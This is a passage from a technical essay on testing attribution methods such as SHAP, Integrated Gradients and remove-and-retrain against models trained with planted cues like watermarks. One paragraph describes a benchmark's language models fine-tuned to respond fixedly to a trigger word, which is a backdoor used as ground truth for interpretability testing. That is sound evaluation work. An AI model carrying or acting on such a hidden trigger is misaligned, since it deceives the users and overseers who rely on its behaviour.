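The usual answer key, which puts all the attribution on the cue, is right if testers discard every model that uses anything else. Zhou and colleagues did this with networks trained on their randomly relabelled bird photographs, keeping only those with more than 95% accuracy. SHAP did best of five methods, but on average it placed only 69% of its total score in the region of the planted change. That region covered an average of 40% of the picture, so a uniform map would have scored 40%. The networks had nothing else to predict the label from, so most of the shortfall from 100% must come from the methods.

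When the labels are intact, testers can't use accuracy as the check and need the edited test sets. They might keep a model only if it follows the cue in 95% of conflicts and its accuracy falls to chance once the cue is removed, which excludes models that can still use the animal when the cue is missing.

Skipping the check can make every method look bad. *XAI-Units* includes two versions of a language model fine-tuned to give a fixed response whenever a trigger word appears in the prompt. One version responds to the trigger more reliably. A method that deletes parts of the prompt put all of its attribution on the trigger word in that version, but only 0.08 in the other. For a Shapley method, the shares were 0.67 and 0.06. All five methods ranked in the same order on both versions, but a tester who had only the less reliable one would probably have concluded that none of them works.

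This rule doesn't test how a method divides credit between two features that a model uses. It also favours conspicuous cues, because models are most likely to rely exclusively on an easily detected cue. Zhou and colleagues varied the font size of their watermark from 7 to 15 pixels, with labels that made the watermark necessary at every size. SHAP gave larger watermarks a greater share of the credit. A test limited to conspicuous cues therefore probably overstates how well a method finds faint ones, which people are also more likely to miss.

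### Accepting a range of shares

Testers who keep the mixed models can work out which attribution shares are compatible with what they know. Zhou and colleagues derive such a range for data with reassigned labels, where each picture keeps its label with probability r. Let p be the model's accuracy, and let a(F) be its accuracy when only the features F are available. Under equal division, the cue's credit is

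v(cue) = ½ [a(cue) − a(neither) + a(both) − a(genuine)].

The credit of the genuine features has the same form with the two roles exchanged, so the two credits add up to a(both) − a(neither). With two equally common classes, a(neither) is 0.5. The cue always matches the reassigned label, so Zhou and colleagues set a(cue) = a(both) = p. The genuine features can't predict the reassigned label with more than r accuracy, so a(genuine) is at most r. The cue's credit is therefore at least ½(2p − r − 0.5), and the total is p − 0.5. Dividing one by the other gives

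cue's share ≥ (2p − r − 0.5) / (2p − 1).

For a perfect model, this simplifies to 1.5 − r, which is 0.7 at r = 0.8. At 95% accuracy, the limit drops to 0.67.

If experimenters measure a(F) by deleting features, the range runs from a model that uses the animal whenever the mark is missing to a model that never uses the animal. In the star and circle photographs, a model that uses only the mark is 100% accurate with the mark alone and 50% accurate with the animal alone, so the mark's share is 1. A model that uses the mark if present and otherwise the animal is 80% accurate with the animal alone when r = 0.8. The mark's credit is then 35 points and the animal's is 15, so the mark's share is exactly 0.7.

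Zhou and colleagues define a(F) differently to avoid using pictures with blacked-out parts. They compare the model's answer to one intact picture with the label of another picture that has the same features F. Pictures that share a watermark also share a label, so a(cue) = p as before.

At r = 1 this definition stops describing the model. The animal now determines the label too, so any two pictures with the same animal features have the same label, and a(genuine) also equals p. For a perfect model,

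v(cue) = ½ [1 − 0.5 + 1 − 1] = 0.25,

and the genuine features get 0.25 as well. The result is an even split, whether the model uses only the watermark, only the animal or both. The definition depends only on the model's answers to intact pictures, and all perfect models give the same answers to those.

The problem also occurs below r = 1. If the animal is always recognisable and the model is perfect, a(genuine) is the chance that two pictures of the same animal received the same label. At r = 0.8, this chance is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, so the cue's share is 0.82 for every perfect model. The definition therefore gives a single value, set by the data, and the range from 0.7 to 1 comes only from the looser limit on a(genuine).

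Zhou and colleagues tested whether attribution follows the expected range by training 120 networks, one for each combination of five planted changes, six values of r from 0.5 to 1 and four pairs of bird species. Every network exceeded 95% accuracy. For watermarks, SHAP's share fell clearly as r rose, and the gradient followed the expected range only on pictures that carried a watermark. Neither method showed the trend for the blur, the dimmed centre, the colour shift or the noise, even though SHAP approximates Shapley values. Results were much the same for easily confused species as for distinct ones, although a model could have made more use of the bird when the species were distinct.

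A share below the lower limit is strong evidence against a method when r is well below 1. The missing trend is weaker evidence. At any r below 1, the cue and the bird point to different labels in some pictures, and a perfect model has to follow the cue in all of them. A method that gave the cue nearly 100% at both r = 0.5 and r = 0.9 could therefore be right in both cases. At r = 1, the lower limit of 0.5 may not hold, because a model could ignore the cue, in which case the correct share is zero.

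### Accepting any sufficient set of features

For a redundant model, testers can accept a heat map that highlights the watermark, the animal or both. They add up the attribution inside all the features that are sufficient for the answer and ignore how the map divides it among them. This rule shows whether a method highlights features that could have produced the answer, but it can't detect a method that always highlights the watermark because it is brighter.

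A text experiment by Zhou and colleagues shows the difference between finding one sufficient feature and finding every such feature. They gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article in the positive reviews to "the" and every article in the negative reviews to "a". The planted cue is redundant because a review usually contains several articles, and any one of them reveals the label.

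Both models tested select some of a review's words and then classify the review from those words alone. The lenient standard required the selection to include at least one article, and the strict standard required it to include as many as possible. Nearly all the trained models met both standards. One, which could select only about 7% of the words, tended to pick the first few words of the review. It selected some articles, which met the lenient standard but not the strict one.

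Zhou and colleagues also tested attention weights, which set how much each word contributes to the network's summary of a review and which researchers often read as importance scores. Over eleven training runs, the articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 10.3% of the attention on average. Redundancy can't explain this low share, because a network that attended to a single article would still have put all its attention on articles. Another possible explanation is that the network passed information between words before it applied attention, so weight on a neighbouring word may reflect information from an article.

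When experimenters know a network's weights, they can compare a method's scores with exact values instead of a list of acceptable answers. *XAI-Units* does this for a hand-built network that computes "or". Integrated Gradients had an error of 0.000 against the expected scores, while a method that multiplies each input by its gradient had an error of 3.287. The second method's error was only 0.066 on trained networks that had almost no prediction error on the same task. A method's error can therefore depend as much on how a network carries out a redundant rule as on the rule itself.

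### Correlating attribution with reliance across models

An attribution method that responds to what models use should give the cue a larger share of the attribution when a model relies on it more. Testers can check this by training models with different degrees of reliance, measuring that reliance with edited pictures, and correlating it with the cue's share. They don't need to know exactly what the share should be for each model.

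Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, built an early version of this design. They cut objects such as dogs and backpacks out of photographs and pasted them into ten types of scene. For the graded test, they trained ten scene classifiers. The training pictures for the first had a dog in every bamboo forest and in no other type of scene. Those for the second had dogs in two types, and so on up to all ten, where the dog carried no information about the scene. The table gives percent accuracy on bamboo forests.

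| Scene types with a dog | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog intact | 97 | 98 | 96 | 95 | 96 | 95 | 92 | 93 | 92 | 95 |
| Dog removed | 78 | 77 | 81 | 75 | 78 | 81 | 93 | 93 | 93 | 93 |

Yang and Kim averaged each method's attribution over the dog's pixels and subtracted the same average for the model with dogs everywhere. They then correlated this difference with the removal drop. TCAV scored best, and Grad-CAM came close. TCAV measures the influence of a whole concept such as "dog" and doesn't score pixels. The other methods' attributions changed much less from model to model.

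The drops fall into two groups, between 14 and 21 points for the first six models and between −1 and 2 for the last four. A high correlation therefore shows mainly that a method separates these groups. With only one model per level, some of the differences within each group could also be due to run-to-run variation.

The drop in accuracy when a cue is removed also misses redundancy. Even when only bamboo forests had dogs in training, the model recognised 78% of them without the dog, so the scenery was usually enough. Yang and Kim did not paste the dog into scenes that had no dog in training, which would have shown how often the dog alone was enough. The drop may therefore understate the dog's importance, and a method that gave the dog a large share of the attribution in that model might have been right.

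A second early design varied the reliability of a caption. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), the paper that introduced TCAV, used pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a word written at the bottom. The word always named the object when there was no noise, and a random word replaced it more often as noise increased. The researchers trained four networks at different noise levels and used accuracy on pictures without captions as an approximate measure of how much each network relied on the object. Accuracy stayed high at every noise level for cabs but rose with noise for cucumbers, and TCAV scores followed both patterns.

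The researchers then showed 50 people heat maps from two methods and asked how important the object and the caption were to the network. People identified the more important one 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were about equally confident whether they were right or wrong.

Part of this result depends on an uncertain ground truth. A network trained on captions that are always correct may do well without them but still follow the caption when it is present. People who looked at the cab heat maps from that network judged the caption more important than the cab, and they may have been right. They also saw heat maps from a network trained on random captions, which could not help it. The ground truth for that network is much more certain, and people still saw no clear difference in importance between the cab and the caption.

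A correlation test can use copies of a network saved at several points during training. With random labels, any accuracy above chance comes from the cue, so the copies rely on it more as their accuracy rises. When Zhou and colleagues measured attribution at such points, the share that SHAP assigned to watermarks rose most consistently with accuracy. Most other combinations of method and planted change showed a slight or noisy trend.

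Correlation is a lenient standard because it ignores the size of the response. In Mohammad and Younis's ship networks, the treatment that sharply cut the flip rate barely lowered the hull's share of the Grad-CAM attribution. Both fell, so a correlation could still be high. Testers should report the slope of the relationship and the share of attribution that a method gives to a cue the model ignores.

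### Comparing models on the same picture

Two photographs of dogs differ in many ways that affect a heat map. Testers can avoid these differences by giving the same photograph to two models, one that learned from an informative cue and one that did not. Any difference between the heat maps must then come from the models.

Clark and colleagues ran the most thorough comparison of this kind. They trained three groups of 25 cat and dog classifiers, each group using five random starting points on each of five splits of the same 9,600 photographs. They measured relative importance, the average absolute score of a watermark pixel divided by the average for the whole picture. A value of 1 means watermark pixels score no higher than the average pixel.

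The table gives relative importance on watermarked test photographs, averaged over cats and dogs. LRP, the method from the 2019 horse study, passes the output score backwards through the network layer by layer. Clark and colleagues tested two variants of it.

| Method | Informative in training | Equally common | Absent in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.37 | 1.29 | 1.77 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.85 | 1.68 | 2.38 |
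| Gradient SHAP | 1.83 | 1.67 | 2.32 |
| LRP-ε | 1.91 | 1.71 | 2.25 |
| LRP-αβ | 2.03 | 1.70 | 3.03 |

An edge filter, which uses no model, gave the watermark a relative importance of 1.69. The watermark's presence in a test photograph explained 45 to 67% of the variation in relative importance, while whether it had been informative in training explained at most 3%. Clark and colleagues conclude that the watermark's visibility affects attribution far more than anything the networks learned.

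The highest values come from the networks that had never seen a watermark, but these are not necessarily false alarms. Those networks' AUROC fell from 89.8 to 87.1 when watermarks were added equally to cats and dogs, and to 84.7 when most of the watermarks were on dogs, so the unfamiliar mark apparently pushed their scores toward "cat". A method that measures influence on the output should therefore attribute some of it to the mark. Networks trained with watermarks equally common on cats and dogs are a better comparison, because their AUROC stayed between 88.6 and 89.2 on all three test sets.

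Clark and colleagues also repeated the experiment with reversed colour values, so that 0 stood for white and 1 for black. The pictures contained the same information and the networks performed almost identically, but Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε now gave the watermarked area less importance when the mark was present. Integrated Gradients did so in two of the three groups. Integrated Gradients multiplies each gradient by the pixel's distance from a reference value, here zero. A light watermark is far from zero in the usual coding and close to it in the reversed one. Some of the extra importance that seemed to come from the mark's visibility is therefore due to its large pixel values, and testers can detect this effect by repeating the test with another reference picture.

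### Could partial reliance explain the weak effect?

The networks with an informative watermark also used the animals. A correct heat map would therefore have put only part of the attribution on the watermark, and one should expect a moderate difference between the groups.

The AUROC values give a rough estimate of how large that difference should be. Removing the watermark lowered the AUROC by 6 points, from 92.3 to 86.3. Clark and colleagues did not test the watermark by itself, but its AUROC alone can be at most 80, which is 30 points above chance. Under equal division, the watermark's share of the credit should then be up to 18 of the 42.3 points above chance, or 43%. If it adds only 6 points by itself, its share should be 14%.

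The watermark covers 12.1% of the picture, so a relative importance of 1.85 corresponds to an attribution share of 22%. For Integrated Gradients, the share was 22.3% when the watermark had been informative and 20.3% when it had been equally common. Across the five methods, the difference was between 1 and 4 points. Even the low estimate of the expected difference, 14 points, is more than three times the largest of these. The comparison is crude, because credit for AUROC over a whole test set need not match credit within each picture. The networks with equally common watermarks may also have processed the mark to see the animal behind it, which would justify some attribution to the mark and reduce the expected difference.

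The 3% figure makes the effect look weaker than it was. Clark and colleagues calculated it over photographs with and without the watermark together, so most of the total variation comes from whether the mark is present. Their means and standard errors imply that, among watermarked photographs alone, the watermark's role in training explains about 11% of the variation for Integrated Gradients and 19% for LRP-αβ. These effects are still small, but a reader who saw only the 3% might conclude that the methods hardly responded to the model.

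Clark and colleagues ran a second experiment in which networks relied much more on the planted cue. They darkened half of the animal photographs and lightened half of the vehicle photographs. Networks trained on these pictures reached an AUROC of 96.8, which fell to 64.3 when the changes were equally common in both classes. Attribution to lightness changed little for most methods and depended mainly on how bright the test picture was. It should have risen clearly in these networks if partial reliance were the main reason for the weak effect.

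Clark and colleagues stored the pictures as hue, lightness and saturation, and the lightness values also carry most of the outlines of animals and vehicles. Networks that ignore overall brightness still need those values, so the share for lightness reflects both the cue and the genuine features.

Partial reliance therefore probably explains some of the weak effect in the watermark experiment, but not most of it. Testers could check this directly by training networks with the watermark on all dogs and no cats, using edited pictures to confirm that some networks rely only on the watermark, and repeating the comparison with those. For the existing networks, they could check whether attribution to the watermark is higher on photographs where adding it changes the score more.

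*XAI-Units* found a larger contrast with geometric shapes on textured backgrounds. In convolutional networks, Integrated Gradients put 95% of its attribution inside the shape when backgrounds were equally common across classes, and 53% when they helped to predict the class. The standard deviation over five training runs rose from 0.05 to 0.22. It would rise like this if some runs relied on the background and others did not, but the paper reports no measurements of each run's reliance. The two conditions also used different test images, which may explain part of the contrast.

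### Deleting what the method highlights

A popular alternative doesn't require knowing in advance which parts of a picture the model uses. Testers delete the parts that the attribution method scores highest and record how quickly the model's accuracy falls. Methods that produce a faster fall are rated better.

This deletion test fails when features are redundant. Suppose a model uses the mark if there is one and otherwise uses the animal. For an image of a dog with the mark, a correct heat map highlights only the mark. Deleting the mark doesn't change the prediction, because the model then uses the dog, so the method seems to have highlighted something irrelevant. Under the "or" rule, deleting either feature alone has no effect, so a method that ranks one feature first and the background next gets no credit for the feature it found.

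Deletion also produces pictures unlike any in the training data. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) showed how much this matters by replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with a constant colour. A ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 0.5%, but new networks trained on photographs with the same damage reached 63.5%. Most of the fall was therefore due to the unfamiliar look of the pictures, and the remaining tenth of the pixels still contained most of the information.

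For this reason Hooker and colleagues proposed remove-and-retrain. They compute a heat map for every training and test picture, replace the highest-scoring pixels with the average colour, and train new networks from scratch on the changed pictures. They repeat this five times for each method and each proportion of pixels, and compare the accuracy with the accuracy after random removal. Gradients, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than random removal. VarGrad and the squared version of SmoothGrad did much better. These are the same two methods whose rank in Adebayo and colleagues' study depended entirely on the choice of mask.

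Retraining makes the redundancy problem worse for planted-cue data. Networks retrained without the watermark can recognise the animals instead, so a method that correctly highlights only the watermark in a cue-only model fails the test. This can happen whenever the data contain a second way to predict the label, as in every ordinary planted-cue design, even if the original model isn't redundant.

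Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may stay unchanged because the removed pixels were useless or because they were redundant. They suggest removing larger and larger proportions of pixels and looking for a sudden fall in accuracy, which would mark the removal of the last redundant feature. In their demonstration, only 4 of 16 features carried information about the label, and a deliberately wrong ranking put those 4 last. Accuracy after retraining held steady until all 12 useless features had been removed. This approach works if the ranking eventually leads to removal of the second redundant feature. But a map that correctly gives the animal zero attribution ranks it no higher than the scenery, so the animal's pixels are removed in no particular order.

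### Recomputing the scores after each removal

Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, fix this with a recursive version for text. After each removal, they train a new model, compute its importance scores, and use them to choose what to remove next. In the watermark example, the first round removes the watermark. The second model relies on the animals, so a good method now highlights them. Once the animals are removed too, accuracy falls to chance.

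On the same 16-feature problem, Madsen and colleagues used the weights of a linear model as importance scores. The recursive test gave the same curve as the ideal removal order, but the ordinary test gave a worse one. On long medical records, which contain many redundant words, the gradient did better than random removal only in the recursive test.

The score for each test is the area between the accuracy curve for random removal and the curve for the method, divided by what that area would be if accuracy fell immediately to its final value. The results depended heavily on the task and the model. On one dataset of sentence pairs, Integrated Gradients scored 57% with RoBERTa and −14% with an older network. A negative score means the method did worse than random removal.

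The recursive version still doesn't test a particular trained model, because every round uses a new one. Madsen and colleagues accept that they evaluate a method on an architecture and a task. A planted-cue test is meant to distinguish the original model in the example from a genuine-only one, but the method would earn the same score with either, because only the order of the two rounds would change.

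Removal can also leak the label. If a method finds that "bad" signals a negative review, the test masks the word in negative reviews, and any "bad" that remains then points to a positive one. Madsen and colleagues suspect this effect in one dataset, where accuracy rose slightly after 60% of the words were removed. A watermark on only one class causes a more serious leak. If a method highlights the watermark on dogs but not the empty corner on cats, masking leaves a grey patch on the dogs only, and the patch then identifies them just as the watermark did. The recursive version can't remove the patch, because it is already masked. Giving dogs a star and cats a circle in the same corner largely avoids this, provided the method highlights both.

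*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) keeps the recursion but drops the retraining. The researchers fine-tune a language model once on texts with masked words, so that masked texts are familiar to it, and then apply every round of removal to that same model. This tests one particular model, but fine-tuning on masked texts encourages it to use whatever features remain. With a planted cue, the fine-tuning may therefore create the redundancy that testers wanted to measure.

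Researchers have also questioned the remove-and-retrain score itself. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, altered finished heat maps without using the model or the data. Such changes can't add information about the model, but they often improved the score, and blurrier maps tended to score better. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, describe a problem with negative scores, which mark evidence for another class. Tests that remove the highest-scoring pixels first leave the negative ones in place, and a retrained network can use them to recognise the object.

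Cai and colleagues propose keeping the highest-scoring pixels, removing the rest and retraining the network. An attribution method would then score well for highlighting a watermark that is sufficient for the answer, even if the animal is also sufficient. But it would also score well for highlighting an animal that the original model ignored, since the retrained network can learn to recognise it. They also suggest retraining only the last layer, which needs less compute and stays closer to the original model. However, the ship experiments showed that retraining the last layer can be enough to change which feature a network uses.

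### One method scored on five models

The five invented dog-and-cat classifiers show how the scoring rules differ. Suppose the watermark covers 10% of each picture, the animal 30% and the scenery 60%. An invented attribution method divides its total score on photographs of marked dogs as follows, in percent. The correct share comes from equal division.

| Invented model | Watermark | Animal | Scenery | Correct share for watermark | Error |
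|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue-only | 64 | 16 | 20 | 100 | −36 |
| Genuine-only | 28 | 52 | 20 | 0 | +28 |
| Partial | 46 | 34 | 20 | 50 | −4 |
| Redundant | 46 | 34 | 20 | 50 | −4 |
| Joint | 46 | 34 | 20 | 50 | −4 |

The cue-only and genuine-only models show whether a method responds to the model at all. A tester who has only the three mixed models sees errors of 4 points and may consider the method excellent, even though a map that always gave the watermark 46% would do exactly as well on them. With only the cue-only model, the tester would see that the method finds the watermark but misplaces 36% of its score. Averaging over all five models still doesn't separate the method clearly from a constant map. The method's average error is 15 points, and a map that gave the watermark 50% regardless of the model would have an average error of 20.

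To accept any sufficient set, the tester adds up the attribution inside the features that the model uses. This is the watermark for the cue-only model, the animal for the genuine-only model, and both for the other three. The raw totals are 64, 52 and 80%, but the accepted regions differ in size, and a larger region collects more attribution by chance. A correction for area is

corrected score = (share inside the region − area of the region) / (1 − area of the region),

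which is 0 for a map with the same score everywhere and 1 for a map that stays entirely inside the region.

| Invented model | Accepted region | Area | Share inside | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue-only | Watermark | 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Genuine-only | Animal | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Partial, redundant or joint | Both | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |

The correction matters most for the genuine-only model. The animal's 52% share of the attribution is less impressive given that the animal fills 30% of the picture. Relative importance, as Clark and colleagues define it, supports the same conclusion. The watermark, which the model ignores, gets 28% of the attribution from 10% of the area, or 2.8 times the average, while the animal, which decides the answer, gets only 1.7 times the average.

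Across the five models, the method's share for the watermark is exactly 28% plus 0.36 times the correct share. The correlation is therefore 1, even though the method's share is 28% when it should be 0 and rises only about a third as fast as it should. Comparing the same photographs in the cue-only and genuine-only models gives the same slope, because the method's share differs by 64 − 28 = 36 points between them, while a correct method's share would differ by 100.

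The method also gives identical heat maps for partial, redundant and joint reliance. This is appropriate under equal division, where the watermark's correct share is 50% in all three cases. But if conflict pictures show that the redundant model always follows the watermark and uses the animal only as a backup, the watermark's correct share for an ordinary marked dog is 100%. The method's error on that model then rises from 4 points to 54, although the heat map is unchanged.
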